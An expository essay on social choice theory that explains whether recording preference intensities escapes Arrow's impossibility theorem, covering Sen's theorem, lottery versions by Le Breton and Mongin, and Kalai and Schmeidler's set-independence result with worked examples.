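# Preference Intensities, the Pareto Principle and Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Social Choice

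## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Social choice theory, a part of economics and political philosophy, studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single collective preference. The members might be voters ranking candidates, or citizens who disagree about taxes, public projects or the distribution of income. The American economist Kenneth Arrow gave the subject its modern form around 1950, when he proved that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of seemingly mild conditions. His theorem uses only rankings, which don't record how strongly anyone prefers one thing to another, and this omission is an obvious possible reason for the impossibility.

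An example from Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, shows how much information rankings can leave out. Pearce has to choose between two alternatives, x and y, for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x and one prefers y, so he favours x. Then a messenger adds that each of the four will get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that doctors will treat only under y. Pearce switches to y, although no child's ranking has changed. To meet the objection that the messenger described the alternatives and not the children's preferences, Pearce offers a variant in which the children speak for themselves. The four say they guess x would be better and ask to go back to playing. The fifth says x would plunge her into a crisis from which she would probably never emerge. Pearce again inclines towards y.

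Two profiles can show the same contrast, where a profile lists one preference for each person. Suppose all five children rank a third alternative, z, last, and each child scores the alternatives on a private scale from 0 to 100. The scores are invented for illustration.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children 1 to 4, in both profiles | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Child 5, mild profile | 99 | 100 | 0 |
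| Child 5, severe profile | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The rankings are identical in the two profiles, but when the fifth child gets x instead of y, she loses a hundredth of the distance between her best and worst alternatives in the mild profile and ninety-nine hundredths in the severe one. A rule that uses only rankings must give the same answer in both, so if it puts x on top in the mild profile, as a four-to-one majority suggests, it must also put x on top in the severe one. Anyone who thinks the difference might matter has reason to find this unsatisfactory, even without being certain that y should win in the severe profile.

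### Ordinal and cardinal preference

An *ordinal preference* is a ranking that shows only whether a person likes one alternative better than another or likes them equally. Economists often write a ranking as a utility function u, which gives higher numbers to alternatives the person likes better, but for an ordinal preference only the order of the numbers matters. Utilities of 10, 4 and 0 for x, y and z express the same ranking as 3, 2 and 1.

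A *cardinal preference* adds information about the relative size of the gaps. The zero and the unit of the utility function remain arbitrary, much as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, so u and au + b express the same cardinal preference whenever a is positive. (The technical name for such a change is a positive affine transformation.) Taking a = 10 and b = 3, and setting the result beside the square of u for comparison:

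| | x | y | z | Gap from x to y, divided by gap from y to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6/4 = 1.5 |
| 10u + 3 | 103 | 43 | 3 | 60/40 = 1.5 |
| u squared | 100 | 16 | 0 | 84/16 = 5.25 |

The ratio of differences stays the same when u is replaced by 10u + 3, because the 3 cancels inside each difference and the 10 cancels in the ratio. Squaring keeps the ranking but changes this ratio, so it yields a different cardinal preference. Ratios of the utilities themselves change even when u is replaced by 10u + 3. The utility of x is 2.5 times that of y in the top row and about 2.4 times in the next, so "two and a half times as good" has no meaning here.

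Here, *intensity* means the size of one of a person's utility differences relative to another of that same person's differences. It therefore requires at least three alternatives. With only x and y, there is a single difference and nothing to compare it with, so a cardinal preference contains no more information than a ranking. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) uses this fact to extend a result about cardinal preferences to rankings. The need for a third alternative is also why the table of children included z. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, repair Pearce's story in a similar way. For each of the first four children, they add an alternative in which that child alone dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. Compared with that outcome, one toy more or less makes a tiny difference in the child's own utilities.

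### What choices between lotteries reveal

The standard way to obtain cardinal utilities is to look at how people choose between lotteries, which assign a probability to each alternative. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences over lotteries meet a few axioms ranks the lotteries by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Her preferences must be complete and transitive and must not jump when probabilities change slightly. They must also satisfy an axiom called independence, which Brandl and Brandt (2017) explain with a coin toss in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*. She prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when she prefers a coin toss between p and some third lottery to the same toss between q and that third lottery. This axiom concerns one person's choices under risk and is different from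 Arrow's independence condition, discussed below. Brandl and Brandt also note that people systematically violate the vNM independence axiom in experiments. Preferences that satisfy all the axioms are called *von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) preferences*.

To measure the utilities of someone who prefers x to y and y to z, we can set u(x) = 1 and u(z) = 0, which fixes the zero and the unit of her scale. We then offer her a choice between y for certain and a lottery that yields x with probability p and z otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1, refuses it when p is close to 0, and is indifferent at some value in between. At that value, u(y) must equal the expected utility of the lottery, which is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. If she is indifferent at p = 0.4, her utilities are 1, 0.4 and 0. These are the 10, 4 and 0 of the table in another unit, and the ratio of the gaps is again 0.6/0.4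 = 1.5. The fifth child in the severe profile would give up x for a lottery that yields y with a probability of just over 1 per cent and z otherwise. In the mild profile, she would demand a probability of more than 99 per cent.

Whether these ratios measure how much a person cares has long been disputed. In his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, Arrow objected that one could just as well square the vNM scale and describe the person as maximising the expected square root of her utility, which would change the gaps but not her behaviour. He added that if vNM utilities settled questions of welfare, people's tastes for gambling would determine the distribution of income. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) likewise holds that attitudes to risk are not intensities, and doubts that they have much moral relevance in an election, where the alternatives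 are candidates, not lotteries.

Pearce defends the connection for a single person. Suppose a coin decides between two states of the world, and a person's payoff in the "heads" state rises from $100 to $150. If she maximises expected utility, she gains half of U(150) − U(100), whatever she would receive on "tails" and whether the increase makes her overall prospects riskier or safer. Since only one of the states will occur, a fixed sacrifice on "tails" can be used to compare gains on "heads", and gains worth the same sacrifice plausibly matter to her equally. No comparable argument supports the squared scale. Pearce presents the defence as a good guess and not a proof, which seems right, since it depends on people coming reasonably close to the axioms. The theorems hold whether or not this defence succeeds, because they need only a utility function for each person, with an arbitrary zero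 and unit.

### Within one person and between two

Lotteries can measure the relative intensities of one person's preferences, but they don't allow us to compare intensities between people, because each person's utility function has its own arbitrary unit.

Adding up the children's scores gives 499 for x and 496 for y in the mild profile, and 401 for x and 496 for y in the severe one. So x wins the first and y the second, which matches Pearce's reaction. If we multiply the first four children's scores by 100, their choices between lotteries stay the same, and so, by definition, do their cardinal preferences. But the totals in the severe profile become 40,001 for x and 39,700 for y, so x now wins. The original, attractive answer depended on giving every child a scale from 0 to 100, which assumes that the distance from worst to best is equally important for all of them. That may be sensible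 for five-year-olds, but it is an additional assumption that we cannot infer from their choices.

Arrow saw no way to justify an assumption of this kind. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), he remarked that difficulties with interpersonal comparison had hindered the search for a definition of the social optimum. Economists had settled for a weaker idea, a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. This gives little guidance for policy because most policies help some people and hurt others. In his 1951 book, Arrow called a person's utility "a psychic magnitude in his mind" and thought it made no sense to add such magnitudes together. For the same reason, he left strength of preference out of his framework. Even if someone could measure it, he argued, a social rule could not use it meaningfully.

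The intensities of the fifth child's own preferences are enough to distinguish the mild profile from the severe one. Claiming that her loss in the severe profile outweighs the gains of the other four also requires a comparison between people. Someone who rejects every such comparison can still hold that a social rule should be free to respond to the difference between the profiles.

### The conditions

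Arrow's framework has a fixed set of alternatives and a fixed, finite number of people. A *social welfare function* is a rule that assigns a social preference to every admissible profile, and its *domain* is the set of preferences that people are allowed to have. The definitions here follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), with additions needed for the later theorems.

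The social preference must be a *social ordering*, which means it is complete and transitive. It is complete if it compares any two alternatives. It is transitive if, whenever society ranks x no lower than y and y no lower than z, it also ranks x no lower than z. A social ordering can include ties but not cycles.

*Unrestricted domain* requires the rule to give an answer whatever people's preferences are. Three alternatives can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so with three people the rule must handle 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. Arrow's reason for the condition was that a society may have to adopt its rule before it knows what its members want.

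*Pareto conditions.* The name covers three separate requirements, which differ in the cases they apply to.

| Condition | People's preferences between x and y | What society must do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | Everyone strictly prefers x | Strictly prefer x |
| Strong Pareto | At least one person strictly prefers x and nobody prefers y | Strictly prefer x |
| Pareto indifference | Everyone is indifferent | Be indifferent |

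Strong Pareto implies weak Pareto. Many statements of strong Pareto, such as Peitler and Schlag's, also include Pareto indifference. Arrow's theorem needs only weak Pareto, which he thought nobody could dispute except on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". None of the three conditions determines how to rank x and y when one person prefers x and another prefers y.

*Pairwise independence*, usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), requires that the social ranking of x and y depend only on how individuals rank x and y. Suppose three people have the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, best first, in one profile, and yxz, zxy and yzx in another. The position of y changes, but in both profiles the first person prefers x to z and the other two prefer z to x, so the rule must rank x and z the same way in both. Arrow's own wording concerned the choices a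 society makes from any feasible set of alternatives, but the pairwise form has since become standard. IIA has been the most controversial of his conditions.

*Non-dictatorship* requires that there be no *dictator*, a person whose strict preferences society shares for every pair of alternatives and every profile in the domain. Other people can still influence the outcome when the dictator is indifferent. The definition requires only that society's preferences agree with the dictator's, so on a narrow domain a person can meet it without having power over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a conformist on a committee of three who always adopts the preferences of whoever is sitting nearest. Under majority voting he is never on the losing side, so he is a dictator in Arrow's sense. On an unrestricted domain, imitation alone cannot make someone a dictator,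 because a dictator must get his way even in profiles where everyone else wants the opposite.

### Arrow's theorem

With at least three alternatives and a finite group of at least two people, no social welfare function satisfies all of social ordering, unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, pairwise independence and non-dictatorship.

Majority voting between each pair of options is the natural rule to try first. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that it can produce a cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

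| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer x to y, persons 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and persons 2 and 3 prefer z to x. By majority vote, society therefore prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. This is a *Condorcet cycle*. Each person's preferences are consistent, yet whichever alternative society picks, a majority prefers another. Majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove that any rule that meets the other conditions will, for some profile, produce a cycle through all the alternatives, so that not even part of an overall ranking remains.

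Proofs more often assume every condition except non-dictatorship and then show that there must be a dictator. The best-known method is to find ever smaller *decisive* groups. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) calls a group decisive for x over y if society prefers x to y whenever everyone in the group does.

If a group can prevail against everyone else's opposition on one pair of alternatives, it is decisive for every pair. Suppose society prefers a to b whenever all members of a group G prefer a to b and everybody else prefers b to a. Take two other alternatives, x and y, and a profile in which the members of G rank the four x, a, b, y from best to worst. Everybody else prefers x to a, b to a, and b to y, and may rank x and y either way. Society prefers x to a and b to y by weak Pareto, and a to b by assumption, so by transitivity it prefers x to y. Pairwise independence implies that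 the social ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x and y. Since people outside G could have ranked those two either way, society prefers x to y whenever all members of G do, which means G is decisive for x over y. Shorter arguments of the same kind, sometimes several in a row, cover the pairs that overlap with a and b, so G is decisive for every pair.

Any decisive group with at least two members also contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose we split such a group into two non-empty parts, G1 and G2. Everyone in G1 has the ranking xyz, everyone in G2 has zxy and everyone else has yzx, which is the Condorcet pattern again. Everyone in the decisive group prefers x to y, so society does too. The next step is to consider how society ranks x and z.

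- If society prefers x to z, then G1 has prevailed on that pair against everybody else, since only its members prefer x to z. By the spreading argument G1 is decisive for every pair.
- If society does not prefer x to z, then z is at least as good as x, and x is better than y, so society prefers z to y. Only G2 prefers z to y, and G2 is decisive for every pair.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive. The group of all the people is decisive by weak Pareto, and splitting it repeatedly must end, after finitely many steps, with a single decisive person, who is the dictator.

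The population must be finite, because with an infinite one the splitting may never reach an individual. There must also be at least three alternatives, because with only two, majority voting satisfies all the conditions. Researchers are still looking for shorter proofs. *Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio 2026) covers the case without ties. It starts from a profile at which nobody has dictatorial power, then uses independence to rearrange it into one where everyone ranks two alternatives the same way and society ranks them the opposite way, which contradicts the Pareto condition.

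### Adding intensities

The decisive-group proof uses only rankings, so testing whether intensities would block it requires a rule that can take them into account. Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, introduced such a rule in 1970 by replacing the list of rankings with a list of utility functions, one for each person. A *social welfare functional* assigns a social ranking to every admissible list of utility functions. The information it may use depends on which changes to the utilities must leave the social ranking unchanged. If these include every change that preserves each person's ranking, the rule can use only ordinal information, as in Arrow's setting. If they include only changes that replace each person's u with au + b, where a is positive and both a and b can differ between people, the rule can use intensities within each person but cannot compare people. Using the same a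 for everyone would also allow comparisons of gains and losses between people.

Loosening the requirement admits rules that Arrow's framework excluded, and one of them might satisfy his conditions. Sen proved that cardinal utilities without comparability are not enough to escape the impossibility, and Brandl and Brandt relate that Paul Samuelson had already conjectured in 1967 that it would survive with vNM preferences. Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship carry over easily, but pairwise independence is harder to carry over because a person's "preference between x and y" could now mean her ranking of the two, her utilities for them, or her preferences over a larger set that contains both. The question is which of Arrow's conditions, if any, a rule can meet together once it may use intensities, and the meaning chosen for that phrase affects the answer.

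## Does recording each person's intensities get around Arrow's theorem?

Recording each person's intensities does not get around Arrow's theorem as long as intensities cannot be compared between people. Sen proved this as Theorem 8*2 of his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. The proof is short, but it requires restating Arrow's conditions for utility functions.

### Arrow's conditions for utilities

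Let u_i(x) be the utility of alternative x to person i, and let U be a profile of these functions, one for each person. A social welfare functional turns each such profile into a social ordering. Sen made these functionals central to the subject, though Morreau and Weymark (2016) point out in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described an equivalent procedure in 1957.

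Unrestricted domain now means that each person may attach any numbers to the alternatives. Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship carry over once we read "prefers x to y" as "has a higher utility for x than for y". Independence becomes *independence for utilities*, which requires society to rank x and y the same way in two profiles if each person's utility for x is the same in both, and so is their utility for y. This looks much milder than Arrow's pairwise independence because a rule may still respond to the size of the gap between a person's utilities for x and y. Adding up utilities satisfies all of these conditions, as Brandl and Brandt note.

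But adding utilities treats one person's unit as equal to another's. To rule that out, we require the social ordering to stay the same whenever we replace each person's u_i with a_i u_i + b_i, where a_i is positive and a_i and b_i may differ between people. We call this condition *invariance to separate rescaling*.

This condition stops a rule from using intensities when imposed together with independence for utilities, but not on its own. We could stretch each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then add them, which cancels any separate rescaling. In the example of the five children, that rule still chooses x in the mild profile and y in the severe one. But it violates independence for utilities, because changing the utility of z changes how much the other utilities are stretched.

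### Sen's theorem and its proof

With at least three alternatives and a finite group of at least two people, no social welfare functional satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence for utilities, invariance to separate rescaling and non-dictatorship all at once.

The main step is easiest to see with one person's numbers.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, in the first profile | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
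| 100u − 90 | 10 | 0 | −90 |
| v, in the second profile | 10 | 0 | −1 |

Under u, the gap from x to y is a ninth of the gap from y to z, and under v it is ten times as large. The middle row expresses the same cardinal preference as u, but its numbers for x and y are those of v. If nobody else's utilities change, invariance requires society to rank x and y the same way for the first and middle rows, and independence requires the same for the middle and last rows. Society must therefore rank x and y the same way in both profiles.

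For the general proof, take any two profiles U and V in which each person ranks x and y the same way. Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton (2004), in *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments*, write out the constants that are needed. For each person who is not indifferent between x and y, let

a_i = (v_i(x) − v_i(y)) / (u_i(x) − u_i(y)) and b_i = v_i(y) − a_i u_i(y).

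The person ranks x and y the same way in both profiles, so the two differences have the same sign and a_i is positive. Let w_i = a_i u_i + b_i. Then w_i(y) = v_i(y), and w_i(x) = v_i(y) + a_i(u_i(x) − u_i(y)) = v_i(x). A person who is indifferent between x and y in U is also indifferent in V, so for that person we can take a_i = 1 and b_i = v_i(y) − u_i(y).

The new profile W is admissible because the domain is unrestricted. It differs from U only in that each person's utilities have been rescaled separately, so U and W have the same social ordering. W also gives each person the same utilities for x and y as V does, so by independence W and V have the same social ranking of that pair. The social ranking of x and y is therefore the same under U and V, which means that, given this invariance to rescaling, independence for utilities implies Arrow's pairwise independence.

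Two profiles that express the same rankings agree on every pair, so they must have the same social ordering. The functional therefore depends only on rankings. When there are finitely many alternatives, some utility function represents each possible ranking, so the functional must assign a social ordering to every profile of rankings. This makes it an Arrovian social welfare function, and by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator if it satisfies weak Pareto.

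We can apply this to the kindergarten. The fifth child's utilities for x, y and z are 99, 100 and 0 in the mild profile. The transformation 99u − 9,800 turns them into 1, 100 and −9,800, and the first two are her utilities for x and y in the severe profile. The other children's utilities stay the same. A rule that meets Sen's conditions and puts x above y when the fifth child hardly cares must therefore also put x above y when she cares enormously, so the news from Pearce's messenger can't change its ranking of x and y.

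Two alternatives alone give us no way to measure how strongly a person prefers one to the other. Comparing them with a third would give us one, but as Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, independence rules out using the third when society ranks the other two.

### A new unit or a real change?

The middle row of the table can be challenged. Multiplying someone's utilities by 100 may only change the unit, or it may mean that everything now matters to her a hundred times as much. Sen himself noted in 1977 that invariance conditions do not distinguish between the two cases.

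Morreau and Weymark illustrate the point with two people whose well-being we measure on a common scale. Alternative x gives them 40 and 70, and y gives them 50 and 50. Suppose society prefers x, which has the higher total. Then life gets worse and all four numbers halve, to 20 and 35 for x and 25 and 25 for y. Society now prefers y, because it gives priority to the worse-off person when anyone is below a certain threshold. If we then halve the unit of measurement, the numbers double, back to 40, 70, 50 and 50. Changing the unit changes nobody's life, so by invariance society should still prefer y. But the numbers are the original ones, so by independence it should prefer x, and the two conditions together therefore rule out a sensible policy.

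Their remedy is to include the scales in the rule's input. Independence then applies only to profiles measured on the same scales, and invariance only to changes of scale that leave well-being unchanged. This blocks Sen's proof because the middle row expresses the first profile's preference on a new scale while the last row uses the old one, so independence no longer applies to those two rows.

The remedy works only if we know what the units on a scale mean, and we can't learn this from choices between lotteries. If all of someone's utility differences grew a hundredfold, she would still make the same choices. We would need other evidence of how much things matter to her, and evidence good enough to detect a hundredfold change within one life would probably also help us compare her gains with other people's. We would then be giving up non-comparability, the assumption Sen's theorem was meant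 to test. The objection is sound, but I see it as a reason to look for comparisons between people rather than a way to do without them.

### Ranking lotteries

If the alternatives are sure outcomes, Sen's theorem already covers vNM utilities, because any numbers assigned to x, y and z could be someone's vNM utilities. But if society must also rank lotteries, unrestricted domain fails. The utility of a lottery must be its expected utility, so the utility of a coin toss between x and z is always midway between theirs, and nobody can rank the toss strictly above both. The rescaling step in Sen's proof still works, because au + b is an expected utility function if u is. But the final step relies on Arrow's theorem, which assumes that people may have any ranking of the alternatives.

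Some restrictions on preferences remove the impossibility, and this one does when there are only two prizes. Each person then wants either the highest possible chance of the first prize or the highest possible chance of the second, or doesn't care, so majority voting ranks all the lotteries without a cycle.

Recording each person's intensities does not get around Arrow's theorem when there are three or more prizes, as Michel Le Breton proved in his 1986 doctoral thesis. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, outline the argument for three prizes, where we can draw each lottery as a point in a triangle with the prizes at its corners. The indifference curves of a vNM preference are then parallel straight lines.

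Any three lotteries that don't lie on one line can be ranked in all 13 ways. For example, take three lotteries that each give a 60 per cent chance of a different prize and a 20 per cent chance of each of the other two. The expected utility of each lottery is 0.2 times the sum of the three prizes' utilities, plus 0.4 times the utility of its most likely prize. Each person therefore ranks the lotteries the same way as the prizes, which they can rank however they like. Arrow's theorem applies to every three lotteries that don't lie on one line, so each such triple has a dictator.

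It remains to show that the dictator is always the same person. If two triples have two lotteries in common, their dictators must coincide, because two different people could want opposite things on the shared pair. Now take any two pairs of lotteries, p and q, and r and s, with q different from r. Choose a lottery t that is not on the line through p and q, the line through q and r, or the line through r and s. Three lines cannot fill a triangle, so there is always such a t. The triples pqt, qtr and trs each share two lotteries with the next, which means that whoever dictates between p and q also dictates between r and s. (If q and r are the same lottery, we can leave out the middle triple.)

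This result is in one respect more surprising than Sen's, because there is still a dictator even though the rule can use a little information about intensity. A person's preference between two sure outcomes reveals nothing about intensity, but a preference between two lotteries can reveal a little. If someone prefers y for certain to a coin toss between x and z, then y's utility for that person is above the midpoint between the utilities of x and z. Pairwise independence lets a rule use that preference when it ranks y against the toss.

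Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, reached the same conclusion for social welfare functionals. His Proposition 3 considers functionals defined on all profiles of expected utility functions over lotteries on at least three prizes. Any such functional that satisfies independence for utilities, invariance to separate rescaling and strong Pareto (including Pareto indifference) has a dictator. The result also applies without risk, for instance to divisions of a budget, provided that utilities are linear.

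Mongin derives dictatorship by way of utilitarianism. Independence and Pareto indifference imply that only people's utilities matter, not which lotteries produced them. He then shows that society must prefer one lottery to another whenever its weighted total of utilities is higher, where the weights are fixed, none is negative and not all are zero. This would allow an ordinary sum if rescaling one person's utilities separately could change society's preference, but it is not supposed to. Suppose two people each have a weight of 1, and moving from y to x raises the first person's utility by 3 and lowers the second's by 2. The total rises by 1, so society prefers x. If we double the second person's utilities, her loss becomes 4, the total falls by 1 and society prefers y. The same contradiction arises with any two positive weights, so only one person can have a positive weight, and that person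 is the dictator.

Le Breton's result needs only weak Pareto. Neither result assumes that the social preference obeys the vNM axioms, so also requiring society to maximise expected utility could not remove the impossibility. According to Mongin, letting a rule compare units of utility between people would be enough to avoid it.

Mongin reports that most decision theorists deny that vNM utilities measure intensity, and that the evidence from experiments that measure strength of preference independently is largely unfavourable. This doubt affects the lottery theorems more than Sen's theorem, which applies equally to intensities we obtain by asking people directly.

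### Sure outcomes or all lotteries?

Sen's theorem and the lottery versions use the same names for their conditions, but Brandl and Brandt show that the strength of these conditions depends on what counts as an alternative.

| Condition | If only sure outcomes are alternatives | If all lotteries are alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Weaker: covers agreement about sure outcomes | Stronger: also covers agreement about lotteries |
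| Independence | Weaker: applies to pairs of sure outcomes | Stronger: applies to every pair of lotteries |
| Non-dictatorship | Stronger: nobody may dictate over sure outcomes | Weaker: nobody may dictate over all lotteries |

The Pareto condition can require much more when lotteries count as alternatives. Suppose one person's utilities for x, y and z are 1, 0.9 and 0, and another's are 0, 0.9 and 1. They disagree about every pair of sure outcomes, so a Pareto condition limited to sure outcomes doesn't rank any of them. But both prefer y, with a utility of 0.9, to a coin toss between x and z, with an expected utility of 0.5. If the condition also covers lotteries, society must prefer y to the toss.

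Non-dictatorship, by contrast, becomes a stronger condition when it is limited to sure outcomes, because it is easier to dictate over fewer things. For example, a rule could rank sure outcomes as person 1 does, place every genuine lottery below all of them, and rank the genuine lotteries as person 2 does. Person 1 would be a dictator over sure outcomes but not over lotteries. The rule is absurd, since it can put a lottery below a sure outcome that everyone likes less, but it satisfies every Pareto or independence condition limited to sure outcomes.

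Sen's theorem therefore assumes less about Pareto and independence than the theorems of Le Breton and Mongin, and its dictator has less power than theirs, who dictates over every lottery. A defender of intensities who wants to resist the lottery versions would most obviously challenge the assumption that independence applies to every pair of lotteries. Brandl and Brandt find it more natural to apply the condition only to sets that contain all mixtures of their members. Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler had already proved an impossibility with a condition of that kind in 1977.

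## What if independence applies only to larger sets of alternatives?

Pairwise independence leaves almost no room for intensities, because inferring them requires at least three alternatives. An obvious remedy is to apply the condition to larger sets. *Set independence* requires that the social preference over a set of alternatives depend only on people's preferences, including their intensities, over that set and its lotteries.

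Independence for triples allows a rule to choose x in the mild profile and y in the severe one when there are only three alternatives, as in the kindergarten, but not when there is a fourth. The choices can differ in the kindergarten because the fifth child's preferences over x, y and z differ between the two profiles. The rule that stretches each child's utilities to a common range and adds them up makes these choices.

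### Samuelson's conjecture

In 1967 Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's impossibility would persist if individuals and society both expressed their preferences through vNM utilities. He did not take this as bad news for welfare economics, because he and Abram Bergson had worked with functions that rank social outcomes for one given profile. Arrow's independence condition does not constrain such functions, since it restricts how the social preferences a rule assigns to different profiles relate to each other.

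Kalai and Schmeidler (1976) circulated a proof of the conjecture as a working paper, which they published the next year as *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1977). Brandl and Brandt compare their model with those of Sen, Le Breton and Mongin. It has these parts:

- There are at least four alternatives, all of them sure outcomes, and people may have any cardinal preferences over them.
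- The rule turns each profile into a *social cardinal preference*, so society has utilities of its own and ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- Society follows unanimous strict preferences between sure outcomes, as weak Pareto requires.
- The rule satisfies set independence.
- The rule is continuous, which roughly means that a slight change in people's preferences never makes the social preference jump.

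Under the theorem's conditions, one person's cardinal preference is always society's. This person has more power than Arrow's dictator, because society copies her intensities as well as her strict rankings.

Sen, Le Breton and Mongin require only a social ranking, so Kalai and Schmeidler assume more in that respect. But Kalai and Schmeidler's independence condition is weaker than the one in the lottery theorems, because it applies to all the lotteries over a set of sure outcomes together, rather than to each pair of lotteries.

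Brandl and Brandt's version of the condition also covers sets of two sure outcomes, so pairwise independence holds from the start. To avoid ruling out intensities in advance, we can apply the condition only to sets of three or more.

### How overlapping sets bring pairwise independence back

Suppose the kindergarten example has a fourth alternative, w, to which all five children give a utility of 0 in both profiles. The first four children's utilities for x, y, z and w are 100, 99, 0 and 0 in every profile. The fifth child's utilities are as follows, with a new profile between the two old ones.

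| Fifth child | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild profile | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Connecting profile | 9,801 | 9,900 | 0 | 9,800 |
| Severe profile | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the middle row by 99 turns her utilities for x, y and z into 99, 100 and 0, as in the mild profile. Subtracting 9,800 from the middle row instead turns her utilities for x, y and w into 1, 100 and 0, as in the severe profile. Neither operation changes her cardinal preferences. So the mild and connecting profiles contain the same preferences over {x, y, z}, and the connecting and severe profiles contain the same preferences over {x, y, w}.

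Independence for the first triple requires society to rank x and y the same way in the mild and connecting profiles, and independence for the second triple requires the same in the connecting and severe profiles. A rule that puts x above y when the fifth child hardly cares must therefore also put x above y when she cares enormously. We reached the same conclusion from Sen's theorem, but here no condition is stated in terms of pairs.

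The construction works for any two profiles U and V in which each person ranks x and y the same way. For a person who is not indifferent between them, let

k_i = (u_i(x) − u_i(y)) / (v_i(x) − v_i(y)),

which is positive because the two differences have the same sign. In the connecting profile, the person keeps the utilities u_i(x), u_i(y) and u_i(z), and w gets

u_i(y) + k_i (v_i(w) − v_i(y)).

These utilities equal those in U over {x, y, z}. Over {x, y, w}, they equal those in V multiplied by k_i and shifted by a constant. If a person is indifferent between x and y, only how z compares with them matters on the first triple, and only how w compares with them matters on the second. So we can give x and y a utility of 0, and give z and w each a utility of 1, −1 or 0, depending on whether it is better than x and y, worse or equally good. Any further alternatives can have any utilities.

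Society's ranking of x and y in the connecting profile must match its rankings in both U and V, so it must rank them the same way in U and V. Since x and y could be any two alternatives, the rule satisfies pairwise independence. People can have any ranking of the alternatives, so Arrow's theorem applies, and a rule that also satisfies weak Pareto has a dictator. This part of the argument uses only society's ranking of the sure outcomes, so it would also work for a rule that took in cardinal preferences and produced only a ranking.

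The connecting profile also helps explain why the remedy fails. In it, the fifth child's preference for y over x is very small compared with the gap between x and z, but the same preference is very large compared with the gap between x and w. A third alternative lets us measure the gap between x and y, but different third alternatives give different measurements, and a rule that must return one ranking of x and y can't follow them all. Someone who wants to keep intensities could reply that a rule should measure the gap against everything available, as the stretching rule does, but that means giving up independence for every smaller set.

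### The same result for rankings

Julian Blau had already used an argument of this kind in 1971 to show that weakening independence in this way does not avoid Arrow's theorem in the purely ordinal case. Kruger and Sanver restate his result and give a short proof in *Restricting the domain allows for weaker independence*. If there are m alternatives and people may rank them in any way, then independence for all sets of a given size smaller than m implies independence for all smaller sets, down to pairs. The proof connects two rankings through a third, which agrees with the first on the smaller set plus one outside alternative, and with the second on the smaller set plus a different outside alternative.

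The same argument works for cardinal preferences. If two profiles agree on three alternatives, we can match their utility scales and construct a third profile that agrees with the first on those three plus one outside alternative, and with the second on those three plus another. Independence for sets of four therefore implies independence for triples when there are at least five alternatives. With a hundred alternatives, even independence for sets of ninety-nine implies pairwise independence. Only independence for the complete set does not, and that requirement is empty because two profiles that agree on every alternative are the same profile.

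For rankings, pairwise independence implies independence for every set, as Kenneth May observed in 1954, because the rankings of pairs determine the ranking of any larger set. The implication does not hold for cardinal preferences, which contain more information than the rankings of pairs. A rule can satisfy pairwise independence while society's intensities over x, y and z depend on how people feel about w.

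Both Blau's proof and the cardinal one need the connecting preference to be admissible. Kruger and Sanver describe a domain on which it never is. There are four alternatives, and people may have only six rankings, written here from best to worst:

yxzw, zxyw, zwyx, ywzx, xwyz, wxzy.

For any three of the alternatives, each of the six possible strict orders occurs in exactly one ranking. For example, only xwyz places x above y above z. A person's order of three alternatives therefore determines their whole ranking, and two profiles that agree on a triple are identical. So every rule on this domain trivially satisfies independence for triples, just as it satisfies independence for the complete set. One such rule is the Borda count, which gives each alternative 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, and ranks the alternatives by their totals. It satisfies the Pareto condition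 and has no dictator. But the six rankings are varied enough for Arrow's theorem to apply, so every Pareto rule that satisfies pairwise independence on this domain is dictatorial.

The argument can still work when a connecting preference is missing, because a chain of several preferences may replace it. Kruger and Sanver prove that the independence conditions for two different set sizes are equivalent on a domain exactly when any two preferences linked by a chain for one size are also linked by a chain for the other. Kalai and Schmeidler's theorem is a simpler case, since people may assign any utility to w.

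### Three alternatives are too few

With only x, y and z, there is no fourth alternative w to connect two profiles. If we exempt pairs, the only set left is the complete one, so set independence rules nothing out. The stretching rule then satisfies every condition, except that it may jump when somebody becomes completely indifferent.

If independence also applies to pairs, there is again a dictator in Arrow's sense, but not necessarily in the stronger sense of the 1977 theorem. As Brandl and Brandt explain, with three alternatives the condition has consequences only for pairs, so it constrains society's ranking of the sure outcomes but not its intensities.

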